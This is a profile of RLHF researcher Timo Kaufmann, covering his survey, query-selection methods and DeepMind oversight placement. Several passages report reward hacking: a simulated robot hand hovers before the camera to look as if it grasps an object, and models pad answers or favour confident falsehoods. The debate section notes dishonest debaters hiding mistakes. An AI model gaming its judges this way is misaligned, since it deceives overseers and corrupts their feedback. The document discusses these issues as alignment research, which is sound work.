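# Timo Kaufmann: career and research on learning from human preferences

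## Who is Timo Kaufmann, and what path has his career taken?

Timo Kaufmann is a doctoral researcher in machine learning at Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität (LMU) in Munich. He works on reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, a family of methods in which an AI system learns its goal from people's judgements of its behaviour. OpenAI used RLHF to turn a language model into ChatGPT, and roboticists use it for jobs that are easier to recognise than to define. Kaufmann is the first author of *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a widely read review of the field, and in June 2026 he began a six-month placement at Google DeepMind in London. (He is not Max Kaufmann, a doctoral student in Toronto who has also worked at DeepMind.)

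On his LMU Munich staff page, *Timo Kaufmann, M.Sc*, he describes his research as combining reinforcement learning with preference learning, the branch of machine learning that works from comparisons and rankings. The aim is for agents to "solve the right problems efficiently and robustly". Much of his technical work so far concerns efficiency, since human answers are slow and expensive to collect.

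### How a machine learns from comparisons

In ordinary reinforcement learning (RL), an agent, such as a robot or a piece of software, tries things out and receives a number, the reward, after each step. From this experience it learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible. Someone has to write the function that computes the reward, and for many tasks nobody knows how. Kaufmann and colleagues ask what the right reward function would be for a household robot or for a car in busy city traffic. A function that is almost right can go badly wrong, because agents find its loopholes. One known loophole is quitting a game early to avoid later negative rewards.

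RLHF replaces the hand-written reward function with a learned model. The agent acts under its current policy, and the system stores stretches of its behaviour, called trajectories. The system then sends a person, the labeller, a query asking which of two trajectories is better. A neural network, the reward model, learns from the answers to score trajectories, and an ordinary RL algorithm trains the policy to earn high scores. The improved policy produces new trajectories to ask about, and the loop repeats. The labeller need not be present throughout, because the agent can keep training against the latest reward model while answers come in.

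The awkward step is getting from answers such as "the left one" to numbers. Most researchers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) for the score of trajectory A, which is the sum of the rewards along it, and r(B) for the score of trajectory B. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the two scores are equal, the formula puts the chance that the labeller picks A at 50%. That chance rises to about 73% if A is one point ahead and about 95% if A is three points ahead. Training starts from the labellers' recorded answers and looks for the scores that make those answers most probable. Suppose the reward model puts A three points ahead and the labeller picks B. The model had given that answer about a 5% chance, so training moves the two scores closer together, and enough similar answers will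 reverse their order.

The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every trajectory's score changes nothing. It also allows for labellers' mistakes and assumes that most occur when the scores are close. But a single answer shows only which option someone prefers, not how strongly. If someone picks apples over oranges and bananas over grapes, those answers don't show which preference is stronger. Kaufmann later built a method, ResponseRank, to recover that strength.

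Early in the survey, Kaufmann and colleagues point out difficulties with the loop itself. The reward model learns to predict comparisons but is used to train an agent, and a model that predicts comparisons well may still produce a mediocre policy. The reward model also keeps changing while the policy trains on it.

### Why Munich

The reason is mostly Eyke Hüllermeier, who heads LMU's Chair of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning, where Kaufmann is writing his thesis. According to LMU Munich's *Prof. Dr. Eyke Hüllermeier*, Hüllermeier took his doctorate in Paderborn in 1997 and held professorships in Dortmund, Magdeburg, Marburg and Paderborn before he came to Munich. In 2011, while at Marburg, he co-wrote a paper with Weiwei Cheng and others that helped to found preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL), the form of RL in which the agent learns its goal from relative judgements.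 He brought this tradition with him when he moved to Munich.

Kaufmann and colleagues trace modern RLHF to that paper and to another from the same year by Riad Akrour and colleagues. The two papers independently proposed replacing numerical rewards with qualitative feedback about which behaviour is better, or which action is better in a given situation. The name RLHF appeared about a decade later. Paul Christiano and colleagues, whose 2017 paper is now a standard citation for RLHF, called their method preference-based.

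Hüllermeier co-wrote both the survey and one of the two papers it credits, so a reader might want to discount this history a little, but it would be unfair to discount it much.

They credit Akrour's paper equally and also describe older systems, such as TAMER from 2009, in which people gave the rewards directly.

### From Paderborn to Munich

Kaufmann's master's degree appears to come from Paderborn University. Viktor Bengs's *Teaching*, a list of courses and theses he has supervised, includes Kaufmann's 2021 master's thesis at Paderborn, titled "Curiosity-Driven Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning". In semi-supervised RL, the agent receives feedback on only part of its experience, and the survey later classified this setting as a kind of RLHF. The thesis title suggests that Kaufmann was working on scarce feedback before he came to Munich.

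Hüllermeier had taught at Paderborn, and Bengs was a postdoctoral researcher there from 2018 to 2021 before moving to LMU in 2022, according to Bengs's *Circulum Vitae*. Kaufmann also moved from Paderborn to LMU. There is no public record of his first degree or of when he began his doctorate, but by March 2023 he was giving talks as a member of the Munich group. He also lists an affiliation with the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML), which links machine-learning groups in the city.

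His early doctoral work was part of a robotics project, "Next Generation Human-Centered Robotics", within the ONE Munich Strategy Forum. At a Hamburg conference on 29 March 2023 he presented *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023), written with Bengs and Hüllermeier. Cyber-physical systems are software-controlled physical machines such as heating systems, self-driving cars and legged robots. The paper proposes that such machines learn how the world looks and moves before people are asked about their preferences. A car's camera, for example, produces a huge number of pixel values, almost all irrelevant to what a passenger wants. If the car has already learned to pick out the distance to a pedestrian and the speed limit, it can learn the passenger's preferences from far fewer answers.

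A model that can predict what happens next can also generate trajectories to show the labeller. The labeller can then judge rare or dangerous events, such as crashes, without anyone having to stage them.

The same talk returns to curiosity. A common way to make an agent explore is to reward it for reaching unfamiliar states, but by the time the policy has learned to seek them out, they are familiar. Planning the exploration inside a learned model of the world avoids this. Kaufmann and colleagues suggested the same approach for a problem specific to RLHF, where the agent must also explore what people want. The slides set out a research programme and contain no experimental results, so they are better evidence of his interests than of whether the approach works.

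By September he had turned to the people giving the feedback, and in Turin he presented *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback* (2023), with Sarah Ball, Jacob Beck, Hüllermeier and Frauke Kreuter. Many researchers test RLHF algorithms on simulated labellers, programs that answer from a known reward function, but real labellers answer late, disagree with one another and need a usable interface.

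Kaufmann also wrote open-source software before and during this research. His GitHub profile features nix-bisect, a tool for finding the change that broke a build in the Nix package system, and a discontinued tool that kept code reviews from getting lost. He also contributed to work on SageMath, a free mathematics package.

More recently he spoke on ResponseRank at a workshop on preferences in AI, which his chair organised with the Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy. The workshop combined talks on training language models with questions from economics and philosophy, such as how a group should vote or deliberate. The programme published by LMU Munich gives no date, but the workshop probably took place in the autumn of 2025 or soon after, because another speaker, Arduin Findeis, presented a "newly released" toolkit whose paper came out in September 2025.

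### The people he works with

Almost all of Kaufmann's papers have several authors, and Hüllermeier is his most frequent co-author. Bengs, who co-supervised the master's thesis, came to RLHF from the theory of choice under weak feedback. His profile at LMU Munich lists talks on "dueling bandits", algorithms that must find the best option using only the results of comparisons between two options. He co-wrote the Hamburg paper and the survey. He and Kaufmann also co-wrote, with others, a 2026 paper on label ranking, the task of predicting how somebody would order a set of options. Bengs has since moved to the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence.

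Paul Weng, of Duke Kunshan University in China, is the second author of the survey. He had been publishing on decision-making from preferences since at least 2013. Weng and Kaufmann also worked with Xuening Feng, the first author of two 2025 papers about how to choose queries for a labeller. One is about choosing informative pairs of trajectories, and the other is about letting people say which of two comparisons is easier to make.

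Kaufmann's work with Findeis, of Cambridge, focuses on interpreting preferences rather than training models on them. Findeis is the first author of Inverse Constitutional AI, a method for finding plain-language principles that reproduce a set of recorded preferences. Findeis is also the first author of Feedback Forensics, the toolkit from the workshop, which measures the personality traits that people's choices encourage in language models. MCML's *Research Group Eyke Hüllermeier* lists the toolkit paper for the NeurIPS conference in Sydney in December 2026.

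Kaufmann wrote ResponseRank with Hüllermeier, Daniel Keim of Konstanz, and Yannick Metz. Metz, a doctoral student at Konstanz and ETH Zurich, studies how people and AI agents can communicate in both directions, including through feedback richer than a choice between two options. Kaufmann is first author on both ResponseRank and the survey, so these two works are the safest guide to his own research.

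### Google DeepMind and amplified oversight

On 8 June 2026, Kaufmann started a six-month position as a Student Researcher on Google DeepMind's Amplified Oversight team, according to his university, LMU Munich (*Timo Kaufmann at Google DeepMind as a Student Researcher*, 2026).

The team's subject follows from a weakness in the RLHF loop. The Bradley–Terry model copes well with a labeller's scattered mistakes, which cancel out over many comparisons, but it does not protect against a labeller who cannot see a flaw and so prefers the flawed answer every time. The reward model then learns to reward the flaw, and collecting more such comparisons only makes it more confident. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes this as the risk that arises once models begin to surpass the people who supervise them.

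Amplified oversight means using AI to help people tell good answers from bad ones when they might misjudge them on their own. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the need for it with Move 37, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played in the board game Go. Even expert players did not realise at the time how good the move was, so a labeller asked to grade it on the spot might well have marked it down. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, describe the team's aim as enabling a weak overseer to give a strong AI system good incentives during training.

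Most of the team's effort goes into debate, in which AI systems argue against each other and a weaker judge decides. A dishonest debater can cheat by breaking an easy question into many hard ones, so that the honest opponent knows there is a mistake somewhere but cannot find it. In the team's theoretical answer, prover–estimator debate, the opponent only assigns a probability to each claim instead of looking for the mistake. The dishonest debater must then show which probability is unreasonable, but cannot because it has hidden the mistake too well. Shah and Farquhar say that the team has not yet published its recent experiments on debate, so outsiders cannot judge how well the method works in practice.

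There are published results on a simpler task, checking facts in AI-written text. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found that combining human and AI ratings based on the AI's confidence worked better than using either alone. Giving the human raters an AI assistant also made them more accurate. But they relied on it too much when it showed its explanation, verdict and confidence, so a persuasive assistant can undo some of the benefit of having a human check. Showing only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust.

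Kaufmann's project during his placement with the DeepMind team is not public. In Munich he worked mainly on learning more from each human judgement, whereas the team works on whether the judgement is right.

His plans after the placement are not yet public. There is also no sign that he has finished his thesis. MCML's list of the group's publications includes a colleague's dissertation from June 2026, but none by Kaufmann.

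## What does his survey say RLHF can and cannot do?

Kaufmann has not finished his thesis, so his survey with Weng, Bengs and Hüllermeier is the fullest statement of how he sees his field. They posted it as a preprint in December 2023, about a year after ChatGPT came out. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the final version in July 2025 and gave it a Survey Certification, which marks unusually thorough or insightful reviews.

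In the preprint, Kaufmann and colleagues offered a broad view of RLHF at a time when most attention was on language models. In the published abstract, they specify that their coverage is fullest in control and robotics, where many of the basic techniques began, and that language models get a separate section. This matters because language-model training changed a great deal in the nineteen months between the two versions.

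### Ten kinds of feedback

Kaufmann and colleagues use RLHF as a wider term than PbRL. It covers any RL in which human feedback defines the goal, and they show the difference with a table of ten kinds of feedback. All ten count as RLHF and four of them count as PbRL. Here they are for a robot that clears tables:

| Feedback | What a labeller might do | PbRL? |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory comparison | Pick the better of two recordings | Yes |
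| Trajectory ranking | Put five recordings in order | Yes |
| State preference | Prefer plates in the sink to plates on the floor | Yes |
| Action preference | Prefer setting a glass down to letting go of it | Yes |
| Binary critique | Mark one recording as good or bad | No |
| Scalar feedback | Give one recording 7 out of 10 | No |
| Correction | Push the robot's arm onto a better path | No |
| Action advice | Tell the robot what to do next | No |
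| Implicit feedback | Wince, or hit the emergency stop | No |
| Natural language | Ask it to be careful with the glasses | No |

It isn't obvious how a wince and a ranking could train the same reward model. Kaufmann and colleagues take their answer from a 2020 paper by Jeon and colleagues, who treat every kind of feedback as a choice. First, list the options the person had. Next, work out what behaviour each option stands for. Then assume that people tend to choose the options that stand for better behaviour:

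P(person chooses c) = exp(β · u(c)) / (sum of exp(β · u) over all the options)

Here u(c) is the average score of the behaviour that option c stands for, and β measures how reliable the person is. If β is zero, the person chooses at random, and if β is very large, the person almost always chooses the best option. When the options are two trajectories and β is 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula again.

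The wider formula also lets a robot learn from an emergency stop, even if the person pressing the button only meant to save a glass. It treats pressing the button as choosing a robot frozen in place, and not pressing it as choosing the rest of the trajectory. If freezing scores two points more than carrying on and β is 1, the formula gives an 88% chance that the person presses the button. A press is therefore good evidence that carrying on would have been worse than freezing.

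However, the designer has to know which options the person had in mind. If someone doesn't press the stop button because they haven't noticed it, they aren't showing approval of the robot. Kaufmann and colleagues report that a wrong guess about the options can badly damage what the system learns or do no harm, depending on the mistake.

### Where the survey draws its borders

The definition is broad, but Kaufmann and colleagues review only work that meets four conditions. The system must learn a reward model, people alone must define the goal, they must give feedback interactively while the agent is learning, and the method must scale by letting the agent continue while people answer in their own time.

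Requiring a reward model excludes methods that learn a policy directly from preferences, even those in the two 2011 papers to which the survey traces the field. Requiring that people alone define the goal excludes feedback from other AI systems, as well as agents that already have a reward function and only take hints from a person. Agents that learn from a fixed set of demonstrations don't meet the requirement of interaction, and systems in which a person must reward every action as it happens don't meet the requirement of scalability.

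This distinction makes sense for robots. It fits language models much less well, and the fit was already imperfect in 2023. Kaufmann and colleagues note that developers of language models usually train the reward model on a static dataset and don't refine it further, so the feedback is hardly online.

By 2025 the gap had widened. Naseem (2025) describes a field moving away from RLHF with PPO, the RL algorithm usually used for it, towards methods that use no RL, such as direct preference optimization (DPO). The survey *Reinforcement Learning Enhanced LLMs* (2024) gives DPO its own section and treats AI feedback as a cheaper and more consistent alternative or complement to human feedback. Developers have meanwhile turned to RL on mathematics and programming tasks, where a program can check the results in place of a human labeller.

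DPO is worth following in detail, because it departs from RLHF less than it seems to. When developers train a language model with RLHF, they reward high scores but also penalise the model for drifting far from its original self, since the reward model is least trustworthy on unfamiliar text. Let k be the strength of that penalty. The best possible policy then takes the original probability of each answer, multiplies it by exp(score / k), and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. DPO's inventors turned this round to get the score from the probabilities:

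score of an answer = k · log(new probability / original probability) + a constant

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the differences between answers' scores, so the constant cancels because it is the same for every answer to a given prompt. Developers can therefore put the right-hand side into the formula and train the language model directly on the comparisons. An answer's score then measures how much more likely the model has become to write it.

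DPO drops the separate reward model but keeps the assumption that one score lies behind people's choices. It also learns from the same kind of comparisons, so much of the survey's material on labellers applies to it too. Nathan Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls preference data a proxy for goals that nobody can write down precisely, and considers it difficult to replace. The survey's discussion of people has aged best, and the part that has aged worst is its assumption that their answers must pass through a reward model.

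### An "important early step"

Kaufmann and colleagues call RLHF an "important early step" toward alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue what people want. They give several reasons why further steps are needed.

People can reliably judge only some tasks. When they compare a language model's answers, they often prefer a confident false answer to a hesitant correct one, because confidence is easy to see and facts take time to check. As a remedy, Kaufmann and colleagues mention helping people judge, for instance with a second language model that criticises the first one's answers. The DeepMind team he later joined works on something similar.

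Agents may also exploit their judges. In a 2017 OpenAI experiment, labellers watched a simulated robot hand through a single camera. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which made it look as if it was grasping the object. This doesn't require an intention to deceive, because RL reinforces any behaviour that the judges rate highly.

It would be worse if an agent changed what its judges want. Kaufmann and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people often form a preference only when someone asks for it, and that the wording of the question affects which preference they form. If so, manipulation is hard to define, because helpful and leading questions both change the answer, and there may be no earlier, truer preference to compare it with.

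Another limit is that the reward model may learn something that merely accompanies the labellers' reasons for preferring an answer. If the more careful answers in the data also tend to be longer, the reward model can learn to score length, and the policy will then learn to pad its answers. This problem looks easier to fix than a judge who can't see the flaw. A researcher who suspects it can show labellers short careful answers beside long careless ones, and their choices will distinguish care from length.

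Kaufmann and colleagues also see a weakness in keeping the policy and the reward model separate. The policy receives only a score and can't distinguish one based on hundreds of answers from one that is little better than a guess, so it has no reason to pause and ask. They point to assistance games as a possible solution, because the agent in such a game starts out unsure of the person's goal and can ask about it.

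Kaufmann's survey refers readers to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper and colleagues, 2023) for a longer list of problems. Casper and colleagues discuss governance in more depth than the survey does. They propose standards for auditing RLHF systems and disclosing how developers train them, and they want RLHF to be one of several layers of safety.

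### When preferences go round in a circle

RLHF also does not determine whose preferences the system should learn. Most developers pool the answers of many labellers, and the combined preferences can be impossible to represent with a single score.

Suppose three labellers rank three answers to the same prompt. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Each labeller is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A reward model that agreed with every majority would need r(A) > r(B), r(B) > r(C) and r(C) > r(A), which is impossible because r(A) would have to be greater than itself.

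Training still produces a reward model. If the labellers compare all three pairs equally often, the Bradley–Terry formula fits best when the three scores are equal. The model then predicts a 50% split on every pair, although the real split is two to one. Which option scores highest can also depend on how often each pair is compared. If the labellers compare A and B more often than the other pairs, A gets the highest score, even though most of them prefer C to A.

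It is less clear how much this matters in practice. A cycle among three poor answers does no harm if a fourth answer beats them all. But a language model can write an enormous number of different answers, and the more there are, the harder it is to count on one beating all the others. The theoretical support for a single score is also weak. It comes from a theorem, published by von Neumann and Morgenstern in 1947, that guarantees such a score for anyone whose preferences obey a few axioms, one of which rules out cycles. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, essentially none of these axioms holds in RLHF, because preferences drift during labelling and depend on context and framing. Drift alone could create a cycle in one person's preferences.

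Kaufmann and colleagues report an answer from game theory. Two policies each respond to the same prompt, and a labeller chooses between the responses. The aim becomes to find a policy whose responses win at least half the time on average against every other policy. Researchers call such a policy a von Neumann winner or a Nash equilibrium, and they call the approach Nash learning from human feedback.

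In the example, a policy that always gives A fails the test because a rival that always gives C wins two thirds of the votes. A policy that picks A, B or C at random with equal probability passes. Against a rival that always gives A, its A answers tie, its B answers win a third of the votes and its C answers win two thirds, so it averages half the votes. The result is the same against a rival that always gives B or always gives C.

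Wang, Liu and Jin at Princeton showed in 2023 that finding such a policy reduces to a problem in which several agents learn from ordinary rewards, so existing algorithms can handle it. Rémi Munos and colleagues tried the approach on text summarization in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023).

They also give a reason for it that has nothing to do with cycles. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* points out that even where the Bradley–Terry formula describes people perfectly, the policy with the highest average score may not win the most comparisons. Suppose one policy always writes answers that score 1, while a second writes an answer that scores 20 one time in ten and answers that score 0 the rest of the time. The second policy averages 2, so RL favours it, but by the Bradley–Terry formula, labellers would choose the first policy's answer about two times in three.

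Nash learning fixes only how a system represents preferences. If most labellers prefer a confident falsehood, it still wins the game, just as it would get the high score under a reward model. A policy that gives A, B or C at random handles the disagreement fairly but doesn't settle it.

### The case for working together

In all of this, labellers pass judgement on work they had no hand in. Kaufmann is the second of ten authors of a position paper that argues for a closer arrangement, in which people and AI systems build a solution together. Dutta, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Problem Solving Through Human-AI Preference-Based Cooperation*, begin from the widespread belief that human-level AI is close. *Computational Linguistics* published the paper in December 2025. Its argument has four steps:

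1. Whatever people believe about human-level AI, complex problems in expert domains are "far from being solved".
2. Solving them requires people and AI systems to cooperate.
3. Today's generative AI makes an unreliable partner. It loses track of a complex piece of work such as a software program, it gives people few ways to express what they want, and it doesn't adapt to their preferences as the work goes on.
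4. Researchers should therefore build systems designed for cooperation. The proposed framework, HAI-Co², has the person and the AI construct the solution jointly.

Dutta and colleagues only begin to formalize the framework mathematically, and they acknowledge the research problems it leaves. The paper focuses mainly on the first three steps.

The opening premise no longer holds for some of the hardest problems in mathematics, though it was reasonable in 2024. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. That is half of a Millennium Prize problem, and the other half was still open in late November, according to Dan Kagan-Kans's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026) and a Yam News report on the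 prize problems. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, came in November. The premise is therefore not true of every expert domain, but mathematics is a poor guide to fields where no program can check an answer.

These results also weaken the claim that AI loses track of complex work. A long proof passes a computer check only if every step is valid, so the check is a very strict test of whether the AI kept track.

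The claim that such problems *require* cooperation needs more care, because there are two possible reasons for it. The first is that the AI isn't capable enough to do the work alone. In mathematics this reason is weaker than it was in 2024, although the Yang–Mills proof builds on earlier human work. The second is that only people can say what would count as a solution. This matters least in mathematics, since the problem was fixed in advance and a program can check the proof. Someone who commissions software for a hospital ward has no such program, and the nurses may not know what they want until they see a first version, as one would expect if people form preferences while answering questions.

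Even with the Yang–Mills proof, people still had to judge some things. The committee of five outside experts that accepted it in November also said, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), that the earlier work had not received proper credit. A proof checker can't assess that, or whether the statement it verified is the one physicists cared about.

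The case for cooperation is therefore narrower, but it still holds for problems where people work out the goal while developing the solution. The paper's other two criticisms, that people have few ways to express what they want and that the AI doesn't adapt as they go, apply directly to those problems, and a proof can't resolve them. They may even matter more as AI becomes more capable, because a strong assistant can finish the wrong program before anybody has had a reason to correct it, whereas a weak one gets stuck and has to ask questions.

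## How has he tried to learn more from each human judgement?

RLHF can require thousands of human judgements, each of which takes someone's time. One of the simulated robot-arm tasks in Kaufmann's work has a budget of 10,000 comparisons. At ten seconds each, a person would spend about 28 hours watching clips to teach the arm one skill. Most of his technical papers aim to reduce the human time needed.

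### The information missing from a comparison

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a single answer contains little information. If trajectory A scores 0.2 points more than trajectory B, the formula gives a 55% chance that a labeller prefers A. If C scores 2 points more than D, the chance of preferring C is 88%. A labeller who sees each pair once will most likely pick A and then C, and the two recorded answers will look the same even though the first choice was much less certain.

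Asking twenty people about each pair would show the difference, with about 11 votes for A and 18 for C, but would cost twenty times as much. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank* that large RLHF projects typically ask about each pair only once. The reward model then has to infer preference strength from how labellers answered about similar pairs.

The strength of a preference matters whenever an action has an uncertain outcome. For example, a robot might carry plates one at a time or in a stack. Its owner prefers a quick job to a slow one, and a slow one to broken plates. The slow job scores 0, the quick one scores 1, and the robot drops the stack one time in twenty. If broken plates score −5, stacking averages 0.7 and is the better choice. If they score −30, stacking averages −0.55, and the robot should make more trips. The order of the three outcomes is the same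 in both cases, so comparisons between them can't show which choice is better.

Knowing how strong a preference is can also reduce the number of questions people need to answer. If A beats B by 0.2 points and E by 2, then B must beat E by 1.8, so nobody needs to be asked about B and E.

### Earlier attempts to need fewer answers

Kaufmann's first proposal, which he presented in Hamburg, was that a machine should learn how its surroundings work before anyone is asked about preferences. He and his colleagues add that this knowledge carries over between tasks, so a car that has learned how pedestrians move can still use it when given a new goal. They cite an experiment by other researchers in which this kind of pretraining made RLHF much more efficient.

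A year later, Kaufmann, Blüml and colleagues (2024) used no comparisons at all in *OCALM*. They gave GPT-4 Turbo a short description of an Atari game and its on-screen objects, and the model wrote a reward function in Python. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, an agent trained on this function scored 32.4, against 33.8 for an agent trained on the real game score. The results were also close in Pong, but in Seaquest the OCALM agent scored only about 60% as much as the other agent, and in Skiing both did worse than random play. People can read the code and find its mistakes. One version for Freeway failed to identify the player's chicken, and the agent trained on it scored zero. But OCALM can't be used where nobody can put the goal into words, which is where RLHF is most useful.

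### Simulated labellers never get tired

It is hard to tell whether a method really saves human effort if no humans take part in the test. Kaufmann had raised this problem in the 2023 Turin paper on real human feedback. A simulated labeller is consistent and instant, whereas real people tire, misunderstand the task or click the same option again and again to get through it. Their disagreements can be large. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a language-model study whose authors agreed with their paid labellers on 46% of a summarization task, and with one another on only about 60% of a small sample. (Labellers in that study picked the best of four texts, so guessing would give 25%.)

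The Turin paper still recommends simulation as a core part of testing, because it takes few resources and treats every method alike. But it criticises researchers for usually counting only the answers a method needs, since a method that asks half as many questions saves no time if each one is three times as hard. Kaufmann and colleagues would measure labelling time as well.

Real people can also provide information that simulated labellers lack. For example, a pause before answering may be a clue to what someone thinks, and it requires no extra effort from them. ResponseRank later tried to use these pauses.

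### DUO: choosing the questions

*DUO* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the ordinary comparison but changes which pairs the labeller sees. The name stands for "diverse, uncertain, on-policy", and the method applies these criteria in reverse order.

DUO begins with the stored trajectories, which go back to the start of training, when a robot learning to walk mostly fell over. Once the robot has stopped falling in a particular way, scoring those falls more accurately doesn't help it walk. DUO therefore calculates how probable each stored trajectory is under the current policy by adding up the log-probabilities of its actions. It samples only from trajectories with above-average totals, favouring the highest, then cuts them into short segments and pairs these at random. An old trajectory can still qualify if the current policy would be likely to produce it, whereas QPA, a rival method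 from 2024, takes recent ones.

Next, DUO selects pairs where an answer would give the reward model new information. It trains three reward networks on the same answers and compares their predictions. Suppose that for one pair they put the chance that the labeller prefers the first segment at 49%, 50% and 51%. The labeller will probably find this pair hard to judge. For another pair they predict 20%, 50% and 80%. Both pairs average 50%, so a method that used only the average would treat them alike. DUO discards pairs for which all three networks favour the same segment and ranks the rest by the gap between the highest and lowest predictions. That gap is 2 percentage points for the first pair and 60 for the second, so DUO ranks the second higher. Disagreement between the networks indicates epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty that more data can reduce.

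The last step removes near-duplicates. For each remaining pair of segments, DUO lists the predicted difference in reward at every moment. It groups pairs with similar lists and keeps the pair nearest the centre of each group. Two pairs that look quite different on screen can still be in the same group if the reward model predicts similar differences for both.

Feng and colleagues tested DUO on three simulated walking and running tasks and four robot-arm tasks. A scripted labeller always preferred the segment with the higher true reward. They compared DUO with PEBBLE, the method it builds on, and with four other extensions of PEBBLE: SURF, RUNE, MRN and QPA.

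| Task | Query budget | DUO's result |
|---|---|---|
| Walker walk | 200 | Best |
| Cheetah run | 200 | Slightly behind QPA |
| Quadruped walk | 1,000 | Best, and close to an agent given the true reward |
| Sweep into | 10,000 | Best |
| Drawer open | 4,000 | Best |
| Door open | 4,000 or 5,000 | Level with the rivals, with about 2,760 queries |
| Window open | 400 | Best |

DUO's clearest saving is on the Door open task, because the other methods used almost their whole query budget to reach the same result. The size of the saving is uncertain, since the paper gives that budget as 5,000 queries in the text and 4,000 in a figure. DUO used 45% fewer queries than 5,000 and 31% fewer than 4,000.

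The other results are harder to interpret because DUO discards near-duplicates, so it asks fewer questions at a time and spreads them over more of the training. Feng and colleagues checked whether this explained DUO's lead by giving the other methods a similar schedule on Quadruped walk. They all improved, but DUO still came first. Part of its original lead on that task therefore probably came from the timing, which other methods could copy.

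They also tested DUO with five kinds of imperfect scripted labeller. It still outperformed almost all the other methods, though it did slightly worse than QPA when the labeller sometimes gave the wrong answer.

One real person tested DUO, trying to teach a simulated four-legged robot to stand and wave its right hind leg. The user answered 150 queries with DUO and 150 with PEBBLE. In ten trials after training, the DUO robot performed the movement every time, while the PEBBLE robot could hardly stand. The difference is large, but one user who already knew the task is a poor guide to how a tired crowdworker would do. The user also did not try QPA, the closest rival in the simulations.

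### Which pair is easier to tell apart?

DUO chooses better questions, but each answer still gives only a ranking. In the same year, *Comparing Comparisons* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a different kind of question, the "distinguishability query", which shows the labeller two pairs of trajectories. The labeller first says which pair is easier to tell apart, then picks the better trajectory in that pair only.

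Take the two pairs from the beginning, with A ahead of B by 0.2 points and C ahead of D by 2. The labeller will probably find C and D easier to tell apart and then prefer C. From this the system learns that

r(C) − r(D) > |r(A) − r(B)|

It now has evidence that C is better than D and that this gap is wider than the one between A and B. The labeller never has to choose between A and B, which would have been little better than a guess.

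Comparing the gaps between options gives far more information about their scores than comparing the options themselves. If someone prefers Z to Y and Y to X, then X, Y and Z could have scores of 0, 1 and 2, or 0, 1 and 100. Asking whether the gap between X and Y is bigger than the gap between Y and Z helps to narrow this down. The ResponseRank paper cites a 1955 result by Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet, which implies that, under reasonable assumptions, enough comparisons of this kind determine the scores except for their zero point and unit, which are also the only differences between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

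The easiest pairs are often the least useful, because the reward model can already predict the answer. Feng and colleagues therefore added a selection scheme that balances how informative a query is against how easy it is. They report that the method learned faster than earlier ones in tests on simulated robots that learn to move or handle objects. They found it particularly promising in classical control tasks, where the best action depends on preference strength.

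It is less clear whether people find these queries easier. The plain-language summary of *Comparing Comparisons* states that they do, but the abstract says only that the query "is expected to reduce the cognitive load", and neither describes a trial with human labellers. The Turin paper's point about labelling time also applies, because the labeller has to watch four clips instead of two. If that doubles the time per query, the method saves time only when it needs fewer than half as many queries.

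How easily a labeller can compare two behaviours may also differ from how strongly they prefer one. A robot that drops a cup is easy to tell from one that doesn't, even if the labeller hardly cares about the cup. A slight scratch on a valuable table may be harder to see but matter much more. A simulated labeller can't confuse ease with strength of preference if its ease is computed from the true scores.

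### ResponseRank: strength without an extra question

ResponseRank infers the strength of a preference from data that labelling already produces, without changing the question labellers are asked. One sign is response time, since people tend to answer faster when their preference is strong. Another is how much several labellers agree on the same pair.

These signals are unreliable if taken at face value. Suppose Anna answers her easiest comparison in two seconds and her hardest in five, while Ben, who reads slowly, takes six and fifteen. Ranking all four answers by speed would put Ben's strongest preference below Anna's weakest. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore compare times only within a group of similar cases, such as the answers of one labeller. They use only the order of the times within each group, which limits the error caused by interruptions. For example, it makes no difference whether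 Ben took fifteen seconds or fifteen minutes over his hardest comparison.

Training then has to fit both the choices and the order of their strengths. For each comparison, the reward model predicts a gap g, the score of the chosen option minus the score of the rejected one. ResponseRank sorts a group's comparisons from strongest to weakest signal and adds an artificial entry with a gap of zero at the bottom. It gets the probability of this ranking from the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices, first for the top place among all the entries, then for the second place among those left, and so on. For two comparisons, where the labeller answered the first one faster,

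P(ranking) = exp(g₁) / (exp(g₁) + exp(g₂) + 1) × exp(g₂) / (exp(g₂) + 1)

The 1 in each denominator is exp(0), which comes from the artificial entry. This entry penalises the reward model for favouring the option that the labeller rejected. In that case g is negative, so the comparison tends to fall below the entry's value of zero, and the recorded ranking becomes less probable.

Suppose one reward model predicts a gap of 2 for the fast answer and 0.2 for the slow one, and another predicts 0.2 for the fast answer and 2 for the slow one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, both models give the two choices a joint probability of 48%, so the choices alone don't favour either model. ResponseRank gives the recorded ranking a probability of 42% under the first model and 11% under the second, so training favours the first.

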